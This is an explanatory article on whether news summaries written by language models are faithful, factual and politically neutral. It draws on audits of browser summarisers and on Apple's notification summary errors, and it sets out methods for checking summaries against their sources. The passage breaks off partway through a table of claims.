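# Truthfulness and neutrality in news summaries written by language models, and how they hold up on unfamiliar topics

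## What it means for a news summary to be truthful and neutral

Automatic news summarisation uses software to turn one or more news articles into a shorter text. Language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict which words come next, now do this in web browsers, phone notifications, search pages and chat assistants. Researchers who study these summaries mostly want to know whether they are true and whether they favour a political side. "True" can mean faithful to the article or accurate about the world, and "neutral" has at least three meanings, some of which conflict.

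Worldwide, 10% of people get news from AI chatbots each week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report. The survey reached almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford, where the institute is based. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Among those who use chatbots for news, 34% ask for summaries, which is the most common use in Canada and the UK.

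People also come across summaries without asking for them. Simon (2026) reported in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 20% of respondents across nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the previous week. In the same survey, 8% used generative AI for news weekly (ECO, *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias*, 2026). The survey covered different countries from the Digital News Report, so the 8% and the 10% do not show a trend.

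### How a language model writes a summary

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To get a summary, a user or a product puts an instruction and the text of the article into the model's prompt. The model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until a token comes up that marks the end. If x is the article, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the summary, and θ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training has fixed), then the probability of the whole summary is a product with one factor for each token:

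P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x; θ) × P(y₂ | y₁, x; θ) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x; θ)

Both x and θ appear in every factor. A summary's source is the article or articles it is meant to condense. The model's parametric knowledge is the information stored in its weights during training, such as who held which office or which country a city lies in. Each token depends on both the source and this knowledge, and nothing in the finished text marks which words came from which.

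Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found a way to separate the two inputs. In one example, a BBC article referred only to "Mr Juncker", but a model called BART wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" in its summary, so the title and first name must have come from the weights. The researchers blanked out a name in a summary and computed its probability twice, once with a model that saw only the rest of the summary and once with a model that also saw the article. For a name of several tokens, they multiplied the token probabilities, as in the formula above. A name that becomes much more likely with the article has evidence there, while the name is suspect if its probability hardly changes. A simple classifier that used both probabilities and whether the name occurred in the article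 could tell true names, dates and figures from false ones about 91% of the time.

The risk of such mixing depends on whether the summariser copies or rewrites. Extractive summarisation copies sentences from the article. It can mislead by leaving things out or taking a sentence out of context, but it cannot invent a date. Abstractive summarisation writes new sentences, so it can merge scattered facts and explain them in plainer words, but it can also combine them wrongly. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from an early system. The article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. The summary called Khan a "former London mayor" and the newly chosen candidate. It took the names and offices from the article but combined them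 into a claim the article did not make.

### Faithfulness and factuality

A summary is faithful if its source supports everything in it. It is factual if everything in it is true of the world, whatever the source contains. An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose that a newspaper in the fictional English town of Aldmouth prints this:

> Aldmouth council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to charge drivers £6 a day to enter the town centre from 1 March. Mayor Dana Reeve forced the reckless levy through in the face of a petition with 12,000 signatures. Shopkeepers fear that customers will simply stay away. Reeve said the money would pay for buses, and pointed to London, which already charges drivers.

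Suppose also that the reporter typed one zero too many, and that the petition had 1,200 signatures. Everything else in the article is correct. A model then produces a summary of five sentences:

| Sentence in the summary | Checked against the article | True of the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Aldmouth council voted 7 to 4 to charge drivers £6 a day to enter the town centre. | Supported | Yes |
| The charge starts on 1 May. | Contradicted | No |
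| A petition against the charge gathered 12,000 signatures. | Supported | No |
| Mayor Dana Reeve said the money would pay for buses. | Supported | Yes |
| London has charged drivers to enter its centre since 2003. | Unverifiable | Yes |

The labels in the middle column follow Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, an audit of the summary features in three web browsers. A sentence is supported if the article supports every fact in it, contradicted if the article contradicts any fact in it, and unverifiable if the article contradicts none of its facts but leaves at least one unconfirmed.

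The petition sentence is faithful to the article but false, while the London sentence is true but not supported by the article. Three of the summary's five sentences are supported by the article and three are true, but they are not the same three. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the summary was checked against the article or against the facts.

In research on summarisation, a hallucination is content that the source does not support, whether or not it is true. Maynez and colleagues use this definition and exempt paraphrase and anything a reader could infer from the article. By this standard, the wrong starting date and the correct remark about London are both hallucinations, but the inflated petition is not. Many people find this odd, and outside summarisation the word usually means a confident falsehood.

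Researchers still disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus but favored allowing such additions, pointing out that a good sports report draws on the writer's understanding of the game. Journalists add things too. In a sample of 500 BBC articles, about 77% of the one-sentence introductions by the BBC's own writers contained something that the article underneath did not support. Cao and colleagues also think that including Juncker's title helps readers who have never heard of him. The objection is that readers cannot tell the addition from the reporting and have no source to check if it turns out to be wrong.

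Unsupported additions to summaries appear to be wrong much less often than they used to be. Maynez and colleagues found in 2020 that over 90% of the additions they examined were erroneous. A year later, Cao and colleagues tested a stronger model, counted only names, dates and figures, and found nearly as many true additions as false ones. In the 2026 browser audit, Xia and colleagues judged that the context browsers add tends to be accurate. The three studies count different things, so their results can't be compared directly, but the direction is fairly clear. Treating "unsupported" as a rough stand-in for "false" was reasonable for early systems but overstates the harm for current ones.

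*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tries to settle the vocabulary by requiring every evaluator to declare a reference world, meaning the facts against which claims count as true or false, and a conflict policy, meaning which input takes precedence when two disagree. In its test case, a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. A summarisation researcher would call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone testing general knowledge would call it correct. When a model summarises an article, the source is the reference world and overrides whatever the model remembers. Real-world facts override its memory when it answers a question about the world.

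Liu and colleagues' proposal differs slightly from the older usage. It reserves "hallucination" for claims that are false in the reference world and would mark claims of unknown status separately, so the London sentence would not count as a hallucination. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers to political and current-affairs questions, is more lenient still. Its raters mark a claim false only when clear evidence contradicts it, and true when the matter is ambiguous or open to legitimate disagreement. The browser audit does not count doubtful sentences as true, so a model could do well on one test and poorly on the other with the same text.

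### Three senses of neutrality

Slant is favour or hostility towards a side, conveyed by wording, emphasis or omission. Neutrality is the absence of slant, but in a summary that can mean adding no slant beyond the source's own, removing the source's slant, or balancing several sources.

The Aldmouth article is hostile to the charge, and no summary can both convey that hostility and remove it. The article calls the levy "reckless", describes the mayor as forcing it through, and puts the shopkeepers' fears before the mayor's reasons. A summary that adds no slant should be about as hostile as the article: "Mayor Dana Reeve has forced through a reckless levy that shopkeepers fear will drive customers away." This is faithful but partisan. The five-sentence summary in the table drops "reckless", "forced" and the shopkeepers, so it comes closer to removing the slant, but its readers won't learn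 that the newspaper opposes the charge.

Attribution helps a little. A summary that begins "The newspaper, which calls the levy reckless, reports that…" discloses the newspaper's slant without adopting it. But the newspaper's choice of facts still shapes the rest of the summary, and a forty-word summary seldom has room for such a clause.

A check for faithfulness will not catch any of this. If the summary left out the buses and kept the shopkeepers, the article could still support every sentence even though the summary as a whole was more slanted than the article, so slant by omission has to be measured separately.

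Researchers differ on which sense to prefer. Xia and colleagues treat a summary that is less partisan than its article as an improvement, and separately count how often the summary of a neutral article acquires a slant. They concede that framing and tone can convey how urgent or important a journalist judges an event to be, and can reveal the journalist's own bias, so a toned-down summary reflects less of what the writer and publisher intended. The editorial standards in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), drawn from interviews with senior experts, instead treat faithfully carrying out a directed request as neutral, and refusing to engage with a requested perspective as a failure of neutrality. Applied to summaries, they would mean that someone who asks for the gist of a partisan column should get its argument without any softening. This seems right for a labelled opinion piece,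 but less obviously right for a phone notification whose reader never chose the outlet.

Balancing is a different task because it needs more than one account. The usual model is Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, which requires writers to present all significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, keep facts apart from opinions, and not exaggerate fringe views. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) adapts this policy for an audit of two online encyclopaedias. Nobody can meet these requirements from the Aldmouth article alone. A model that supplied the missing case for the charge from memory would be adding unsupported content, so balancing a summary of a single article makes it less faithful to that article.

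Even with several sources, someone has to decide what counts as "in proportion". In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no system can fully achieve it, because the midpoint between left and right is also a political position and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. They conclude that neutrality is a matter of degree and recommend ways to approximate it. One is to present all reasonable views, though they warn that this can lend weak claims the same standing as strong ones, which they call "both-sidesism".

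### When a topic is unfamiliar

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The simplest kind of unfamiliar story is one that happened after the cutoff. If Aldmouth council voted last week, no model now in use was trained on news of the vote. A story can also contradict what the model learned. If Reeve unseated a long-serving mayor after the cutoff, the article names Reeve as mayor, but the model's weights still hold the predecessor's name. This disagreement between the source and the model's parametric knowledge is called a knowledge conflict. If the old name appears in the model's summary as the current mayor, it is an outdated hallucination, which is an unsupported statement that used to be true.

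Some stories are unfamiliar whatever their date because they concern people or places that few texts mention, such as most small-town councillors. Others are unfamiliar because they present well-known facts in an unusual form. A model that learned to summarise from finished news reports may handle a live blog, a court judgment or a transcript less well, even when its training data often mentioned the people involved.

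Summaries of recent events and of obscure subjects may go wrong for different reasons. A storm that struck last night came after every model's training cutoff, but it contradicts little that a model has learned. An equally recent change of government does conflict with what the model learned. With an obscure village, the danger is probably that the model makes a plausible but wrong guess, such as naming the wrong county or confusing a resident with a more famous person of the same name.

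News combines these difficulties more than most kinds of text. A biography of Napoleon will read much the same next year, but a death toll, a suspect's name or the holder of an office may change within a week, so a summary that was factual on Monday can be false by Wednesday. To allow for this, Wilde and colleagues replace roughly 500 of their about 3,000 test questions every month and judge each claim by the information available on the day the model answered. Retraining does not remove the problem, because news continues to appear after the newer model's cutoff.

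### Summarising an article and finding the news

So far the model has been given the article, but often it has to find its own sources. An AI assistant is a chat product that searches the web and answers in its own words. When someone asks one whether Aldmouth is going to charge drivers, without providing a source, the assistant has to choose search terms, pick among the results, and work out which are reliable and current before it summarizes anything. If it relies on a report from the week before the vote, it may reply that the council is still considering the plan, which is faithful to the report but wrong because the council has since voted.

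Results for one task therefore do not apply to the other. Xia and colleagues note that earlier audits with worrying error rates had tested chatbots that searched for and combined sources, whereas theirs tested browsers that summarised a single open page. An assistant's choice of sources needs a separate grade. Wilde and colleagues sort each cited source into one of six types, from primary documents down to informal posts, and flag outlets where a state has compromised editorial independence.

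AI Overviews are the summaries Google generates at the top of its search pages. The Reuters Institute found that Google disables them for certain searches on breaking or developing news and shows a row of links to original reporting instead.

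## How factual errors enter the summary of an article

Models can make factual errors even when they have the whole article. In the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, the browser had the page open, yet about one in six summary sentences contradicted the article or went beyond it. Few of these sentences were inventions, and most came from ordinary steps in shortening a text, such as combining two people's statements or cutting a qualifier, which a hurried human sub-editor could also get wrong.

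### An audit of three browsers

For the audit, which appeared in July 2026, Xia and colleagues randomly selected 1,000 political articles from each of 15 US outlets (five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning), all dated January 2024 to June 2025. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in Google Chrome (which uses Gemini for summaries), Microsoft Edge (Copilot) and Perplexity Comet, ran the browser's own summary feature and saved the result. Each article was summarised in a new conversation so that earlier articles could not affect the summary. After excluding very short articles and pages with only video or audio, the researchers had 13,777 articles that all three browsers had summarised, for a total of 41,331 summaries.

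A language model, GPT-5.5, then split each summary into sentences and labelled every sentence against the article. On 880 sentences that people had also labelled, it agreed with them 94% of the time. In an average summary the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the remaining 14.7% were unverifiable. The browsers differed a good deal:

| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
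|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |

Edge had the best average, but Comet produced the most summaries without a fault. Either Comet's faults are concentrated in fewer summaries or its summaries are shorter. The last column probably matters more to someone who reads a single summary. In Chrome, about seven in eight summaries had at least one sentence that the article did not fully support. This figure overstates how much of the text was wrong, because one wrong detail makes a long and otherwise correct sentence count as not fully supported.

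The accuracy scores cover only cases in which the browser could apparently read the article, so they leave out one kind of failure. Chrome sometimes returned a plausible summary of a page whose text was hidden behind a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. The researchers discarded 628 such responses from Chrome and seven each from Edge and Comet.

### What goes wrong in condensing

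To find out why sentences failed, one annotator went through the 880 hand-labelled sentences, which came from 90 summaries of 30 articles. The annotator judged that 163 of them were faulty and sorted these by cause:

| Cause | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or deeds credited to the wrong people | 11 | 40 | 51 |
| Something implied turned into a statement | 0 | 37 | 37 |
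| Inexact wording, including lost qualifiers | 6 | 21 | 27 |
| True background added | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Text taken from elsewhere on the page | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Invention | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| A mistake in the article put right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All faulty sentences | 19 | 144 | 163 |

Misattribution made up 57.9% of the contradicted sentences and was also the largest group among the unverifiable ones. It usually happens when a model shortens the text by combining statements from different people. If one person said X and another said Y, the summary has both of them saying X and Y. One article in the sample concerned immigration raids expected in Chicago. A single rights advocate had spoken of about 200 agents and of sweeps before dawn, while local officials had only expected raids in several cities. In the summary, "rights advocates and local officials" had anticipated all of it. The numbers were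 right, but the advocate's estimate was wrongly attributed to officials as well. Xia and colleagues point out that many of the contradictions are small, such as a plural where the article had a singular. One summary credited a book to an article's authors when only one of them had written it, with other people.

A summary may also state what the article only implied. An article can lead readers to a conclusion through the order of its facts and its choice of quotations. A summary has no room for that build-up, so the model writes down the conclusion. In the audit's example, the article reported that a list of books removed from a library appeared to be based on keywords. The summary added that the keywords related to gender and diversity and that academic merit had not been the criterion. Readers of the full article might well have inferred the same, but the outlet had not stated it.

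Qualifiers are easy to cut, and cutting them can change a claim. One article said Donald Trump had made "few attempts" to reconcile with Nikki Haley and her supporters, but the summary said he had made none. A sentence-by-sentence check can miss some lost hedges. When the researchers separately read articles whose summaries had become more fearful or negative in all three browsers, they often found that the caution had been spread over the whole article. An MSNBC piece spent 20 paragraphs examining the promised "DOGE dividend checks", proposed payments to Americans from federal spending cuts, with arithmetic and quotations from both sides. The summaries began by saying that the payments were almost certainly not coming and had never been realistic. The article supports that claim, but the summaries left out the reasoning behind it.

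Facts that are not in an article can enter its summary from the model's weights or from the rest of the web page. One summary correctly called the Sensex and the Nifty "Indian benchmarks", though the article named the two share indexes without saying which country they belonged to. Another summary, of a report on a fire in San Mateo County, California, put the fire in Redwood City, a name that appeared only in the title of an embedded video. This did no harm because the video was about the same fire, but a page can also carry links and captions for unrelated stories. A tool that receives only the article's text cannot pick up facts from the rest of the page.

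Outright invention was rare. One summary attributed Trump's refusal to name a date or target cities to "security concerns", but the article gave no reason. Another, of an article about Trump's criminal trial in Manhattan, included a Michigan case about "fake electors" that the article never mentioned. Both inventions would be plausible in a news report, so a reader would have little reason to doubt them. Xia and colleagues estimate that about 0.9% of all summary sentences contain a made-up claim. But summaries in the sample averaged almost ten sentences, and the nine inventions were in nine different summaries, so one summary in ten had one. With only 90 summaries, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

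These counts do not cover omission. In *NTS-CoT*, a study of news timelines, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to check 300 summaries that each merged several reports of one event. The volunteers found that 23.7% left out important information. In one example, the summary mentions Saleh's arrival in the United States but omits that he came for medical treatment. The volunteers also found unfaithful content in 28.6% of 1,500 summaries of single articles. The study's experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, so these rates probably overstate the problem in current products.

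### How models learned to add facts

Summarisers' tendency to add facts comes partly from the data on which researchers trained earlier models. XSum, a widely used collection, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the introductory sentence a BBC journalist wrote for the article, removed from the text to serve as the model answer. Journalists tend to give a person's full name and office, or the place and year, in that first sentence and not repeat them, so the remaining text often lacks facts that the "correct" summary contains.

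Training rewarded the model for making the words of the reference summary more probable, whether or not the article supported them. A model trained on many thousands of articles paired with summaries containing unsupported details could learn to add specific details that were not in the article.

The human ratings that Maynez and colleagues collected in 2020 fit this account. Raters found material that was not in the article in 63% to 72% of the summaries by four models, and in 73% of the BBC introductions that the models were trained on. But 17% to 20% of the models' summaries distorted facts that were in the article, compared with 7% of the BBC introductions. The models seem to have learned from their training data to add material, but much of the distortion came from the models themselves.

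Cao and colleagues examined 2,838 names, dates and figures in 800 XSum summaries by BART, then one of the strongest models. About 30% had no support in the article, though roughly half of those were true. For example, when an article described an injured chameleon found in Marl Park, BART correctly added that the park was in Cardiff. In a summary about the anniversary of a siege in Sydney, it wrongly named the site as the "Waverley cafe". In a few other cases, BART misplaced a detail from the article. When a man from Swansea died in the collapse of a power station, it wrote that the power station was in Swansea.

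The researchers trained a second model on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail to find out where the true additions came from. Many of the facts that were likely under the XSum-trained model were very improbable under the second, and they appeared more often in similar XSum articles than in similar CNN and Daily Mail ones. BART apparently learned much of its background knowledge from other BBC stories during this last stage of training, not only from the far larger body of text it was trained on earlier.

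They also divided XSum into about 50,000 pairs in which the article contained every name in the reference summary and about 150,000 in which at least one was missing. BART produced fewer true names when they trained it on more of the flawed pairs, according to their automatic classifier, but its score on ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with the reference, went up. Choosing between the models by ROUGE alone would therefore have favored the less truthful one.

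Additions are much rarer now. BART's one-sentence summaries averaged just over one unsupported name, date or figure each. In the browser audit, 28 of 880 sentences contained added background or an invention. Better models explain only part of the decline, because the browsers had the complete article, including the introductory sentence that XSum removes.

### Whether a true addition is an error

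Under the audit's rules, a true detail counts against a summary if the article doesn't support it, such as calling the Sensex Indian. Whether true additions were accepted used to make a large difference. In the BART sample, the article supported 68% of the names, dates and figures, and counting true additions as correct raises the acceptable share to 83%. In the audit's hand-checked sample, accepting true background and the one corrected mistake raises the share of good sentences only from 81.5% to 83.8%.

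Cao and colleagues would accept true additions because they help readers, and "Cardiff" does help anyone who has never heard of Marl Park. But readers also use a summary to learn what a particular outlet published. In the audit, one summary corrected an article that had given a chapter title as the title of Anthony Fauci's memoir, replacing it with the book's real title, *On Call*. Readers got the right title but could not have known that the outlet had made a mistake, and anyone who quoted the outlet from the summary would have misquoted it. Some additions can also go out of date. Marl Park's location will not change, but Jean-Claude Juncker, whose title BART once correctly supplied, left the presidency of the European Commission in 2019. Accepting true additions seems reasonable for geography and other settled background, but for offices, ages and running totals the gain in clarity is probably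 not worth the risk.

### Where a fact stands in a long source

Most news articles are short by the standards of current models, but a live blog, an official report or a set of articles about one event can be far longer. In a long source, the position of a fact may affect whether the summary gets it right. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, using models of the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 generation. Their material included sets of five or ten news articles on one event, and scientific papers cut into sections.

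A summary of several articles can look inaccurate when it is checked against only one of them. If a summary has five sentences, each faithful to a different one of five articles, it would score only 20% against any single article, although nothing in it is wrong. Wan and colleagues therefore used MiniCheck, a smaller model trained to check claims against a text, to score every sentence against every document. They matched each sentence to the document that supported it best, then compared the scores by the document's position in the input. In most of the collections, sentences drawn from the first and last documents were more faithful than those from the middle. Earlier studies had found that models make less use of the middle of a long input, and Wan and colleagues suspected that models would therefore be more likely to make things up about it.

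The evidence is weaker for news than for science. When the researchers moved the most relevant news articles to the top, middle or bottom of a set of five, GPT-4o's faithfulness scores barely changed (90.0%, 89.0% and 90.6%). With medical papers, scores were slightly higher for the middle position. MiniCheck, the tool used to measure faithfulness, was also unreliable on news. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful cases, was 84.8% on human-labelled summaries of medical papers but only 56.6% and 49.3% on the two news collections. Guessing would give 50%. A smaller check with GPT-4o as the judge showed similar trends, but GPT-4o was not much better at judging news.

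The remedies tested helped little overall. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the beginning or the end often helped with that part, but telling it to focus on the middle did not reliably help. Summarising the documents separately and then merging the results made the summaries less faithful.

The browser audit is somewhat reassuring about ordinary articles and newer models. After controlling for browser, topic, outlet and summary length, Xia and colleagues found that longer articles received slightly more accurate summaries than shorter ones. They did not track where each fact appeared in the article, so summaries could still be less accurate about facts in the middle of a very long article.

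### Apple's notification summaries

A model summarizing phone notifications has much less text to work from. Apple's notification summaries, which arrived on iPhones in October 2024, reduce several notifications from the same app to one sentence (MacRumors, *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps*, 2025). For a news app, the input is a handful of headlines. The developer Willison (2024) believed the summaries came from an Apple model running on the device, with about three billion parameters, which is small for a language model.

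In December 2024, some users received a summary under the BBC's name stating that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this. Willison recorded another case, in which a summary turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested". Engadget's *Apple will more clearly label Apple Intelligence notification summaries soon* reports that other summaries of BBC alerts falsely stated, before the final, that a darts player had won the world championship, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

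The Netanyahu error resembles the lost qualifiers in the browser audit, but its effect is much greater. A headline is already compressed, so removing almost any word loses part of the news, and this summary dropped "warrant". In a ten-sentence summary, another sentence might have corrected the mistake, but this was a single line on a lock screen, and it appeared to come from the newspaper itself.

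The BBC complained in December 2024. Apple promised in January 2025 to label the summaries more clearly, which critics thought inadequate, and later that month it switched them off for news and entertainment apps. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted them to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. No summariser in the browser audit would meet that standard. Apple kept the feature for other apps but put the summaries in italics, warned users that it was still in testing, and let them turn it off for individual apps from the lock screen, according to Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta*.

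Apple brought back news summaries in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26, and then in the general release. Users now have to turn them on, and can report a bad one. A red warning on the settings screen says that summarising may change the meaning of the original headlines and tells users to verify the information. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* noted that no other category of app carries such a warning. These changes warn users about the risk but don't reduce it, and users who follow the advice have to open the original notifications, so the summaries save them no reading.

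One reviewer tried the restored feature and then turned it off. In TechRadar's *Jag har stängt av den här Apple Intelligence-funktionen i iOS 26* (Swedish for "I have turned off this Apple Intelligence feature in iOS 26"), the reviewer thought it was somewhat improved but still sometimes wrong. More often, the summaries of long or multiple messages were accurate but left out important details. The review describes one person's experience across all kinds of apps and gives no error rate for news. In June 2026 Apple announced a new generation of its AI features built on its latest models, which may have changed how often the summaries contain errors.

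## How a summary is checked against its source

Checking a summary by hand is slow because someone has to read the whole article and look for each of the summary's statements in it. People also often disagree about the result. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, tried having online workers label summary sentences, but the workers agreed too seldom for the labels to be usable. Researchers have therefore built automatic checks. These differ mainly in which text they compare the summary with and how much of the summary they check at a time.

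### Word overlap

For many years the standard score for summaries was ROUGE, which compares a summary with a reference summary written by a person, not with the article. It counts the words the two summaries share (ROUGE-1) or the pairs of neighbouring words they share (ROUGE-2). Dividing this count by the number of words or pairs in the summary gives precision, and dividing it by the number in the reference gives recall. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

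Suppose the reference for the Aldmouth article contains the sentence "Mayor Dana Reeve said the money would pay for buses", and a model writes the same sentence with "Price" instead of "Reeve". Nine of the ten words match, so ROUGE-1 is 90%. Another model writes "The proceeds will fund public transport, according to Reeve", which is correct but scores only 21% because it shares just "the" and "Reeve" with the reference. ROUGE gives the mayor's name the same weight as "the", so it does not distinguish a changed name from a harmless change of wording.

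Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, asked people to judge whether summaries agreed with their articles, and correlated the judgments with automatic scores. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For ROUGE-2, one of the automatic scores, the correlation was 0.18 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.09 on XSum.

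### Entailment

Entailment models can compare a summary with the article itself. Given two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, such a model estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. When the article is the premise and a summary sentence is the hypothesis, these outcomes mean that the sentence is supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Early entailment models were trained on pairs of short sentences, and they did little better than guessing on summaries of news articles.

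Kryściński and colleagues responded by making training data that resembled the task. They took sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles and produced correct versions by translating them into another language and back. They produced incorrect versions by swapping a name or number for another from the same article, changing a pronoun, or adding or removing a "not". They trained a model called FactCC on about a million such examples to label a summary sentence as consistent or inconsistent with its article. On 503 hand-labelled sentences, FactCC's accuracy was 74% with both labels weighted equally, compared with about 52% for similar models trained on existing entailment or fact-checking data.

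A version of FactCC that also highlights suspect words caught a typical error. An article cited the publicist Angela Moore as saying that the musician B.B. King was back home with his grandchildren, but a summary said that Moore was back home. FactCC was weaker on mistakes that a simple swap wouldn't produce, such as violations of common sense. Because it checks one summary sentence at a time, it also misses errors between sentences, such as events in an impossible order.

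*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) uses ordinary entailment models but splits the article into pieces of the length those models were trained on. In the paper's example, a model given a whole article and a three-sentence summary assigned a probability of 0.91 that the article entailed the summary, although the third sentence had no support. SummaC instead compares every article sentence with every summary sentence, keeps the highest score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores. In the example, the highest scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scored 0.67 and the low score identified the unsupported sentence.

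The Aldmouth article has four sentences and its summary five, which makes 20 pairs. The entailment scores below are invented but plausible:

| Article sentence | Vote and £6 charge | Starts 1 May | Petition | Money for buses | London since 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council voted 7 to 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Reeve forced it through despite petition | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
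| Shopkeepers fear losing customers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reeve on buses and London | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Best score | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.30 |

The bottom row averages 0.62, which is an average score and not the share of supported sentences. Judging the summary from this score requires a cut-off, usually chosen by trying several on summaries that people have labelled. The sentence about buses loses a little because the article gives Reeve's first name and office in a different sentence from the remark. A summary sentence that draws on several parts of the article can lose much more, which is why Kryściński and colleagues had preferred to check each sentence against the whole article. The London sentence gets partial credit because the article does mention that London charges drivers.

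A refined version of SummaC uses learned weights to combine all the scores for each summary sentence, instead of keeping only the highest. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections of labelled summaries, five points above earlier methods. The basic rule of keeping the highest score has stayed in use longer than the entailment models of 2021. Wan and colleagues compared ways of scoring a summary against several long documents, one document at a time. The best method was again to take each summary sentence's highest score across the documents, then average those scores over the summary.

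### Questions and events

If a summary agrees with its article, a question about the summary should have the same answer in both. Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a method called QAGS. Software picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and a model writes questions that those phrases could answer. A second model answers up to 20 of these questions, once from the summary and once from the article. The final score is the average word overlap between the paired answers.

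One example in the QAGS paper is a report of a rugby match in which Joel Moon scored his first try of the season. The summary credited the try to Kevin Sinfield. Asked "Who scored their first try of the season?", the model answered "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article. The differing answers show a reader where the error is. QAGS scores correlated with human judgments at 0.55 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, three times the correlation for ROUGE-2, but at only 0.17 on XSum.

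Comparing answers by their words has some of the same problems as ROUGE. The question "When does the Aldmouth charge start?" gets the answer "1 May" from the summary and "1 March" from the article. The answers share one word of two, so the wrong date gets half marks. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the word count with a model trained on people's ratings of answers. It also dropped questions that the summary could not answer, since these are usually badly written. Any question that the article could not answer scored zero, as the year 2003 in the London sentence would. The method beat earlier question-answering methods by an average of 14% on Laban and colleagues' collections, and adding entailment scores improved it further.

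Questions about names and noun phrases can still miss a changed verb. If the summary said that Aldmouth council had rejected the charge, the question "What did the council reject?" might get the answer "a £6 charge" from the article, because the answering model picks the closest match.

Event extraction, which turns sentences into structured records, puts more weight on what happened. A sentence about the arrest of over 450 people becomes an "arrest" event, with "over 450 people" in the role of those arrested. *Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (You, Touileb and colleagues, 2025) extracted events from 33 Norwegian news articles, three human summaries of each article, and summaries by six open models. It then calculated the shares of each summary's event types, roles and participants that also appeared in the article, and averaged the three.

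At least 93% of the event types in every model's summaries also appeared in the articles. The researchers found that the models' summaries often covered different events from the human ones, a kind of omission that entailment scores cannot show. But the method depends heavily on the extraction software. Normistral-11b, a Norwegian model, ranked first of six when software extracted the articles' events and fifth when the researchers used events that people had marked. With software extraction, the human summaries also scored below those of all six models, so summaries may score higher partly because they stay close to the article's wording. The scheme has only 34 event types, so some events, such as a council vote on a road charge, may not fit any of them.

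### Splitting a summary into claims

Most recent checks use a model judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's output. The judge receives the article, a piece of the summary and written instructions, and returns a label, often with a reason. Since one sentence can contain several facts, many researchers first have a model split the summary into claims that each state a single fact.

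*MaxIM* (2026) uses a typical procedure. A small, cheap model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) rewrites the text as a list of full sentences with one fact each, replaces pronouns with the names they stand for, and leaves nothing out. A stronger model then checks each claim against the source. Applied to the Aldmouth summary, this could give nine claims:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Aldmouth council voted to charge drivers to enter the town centre. | Supported |
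| The vote was 7 to 4. | Supported |
| The charge is £6 a day. | Supported |
| The charge starts on 1 May. | Contradicted |
| A petition against the charge gathered 12,000 signatures. | Supported |
| Dana Reeve is the mayor. | Supported |
| Reeve said the money would pay for buses. | Supported |
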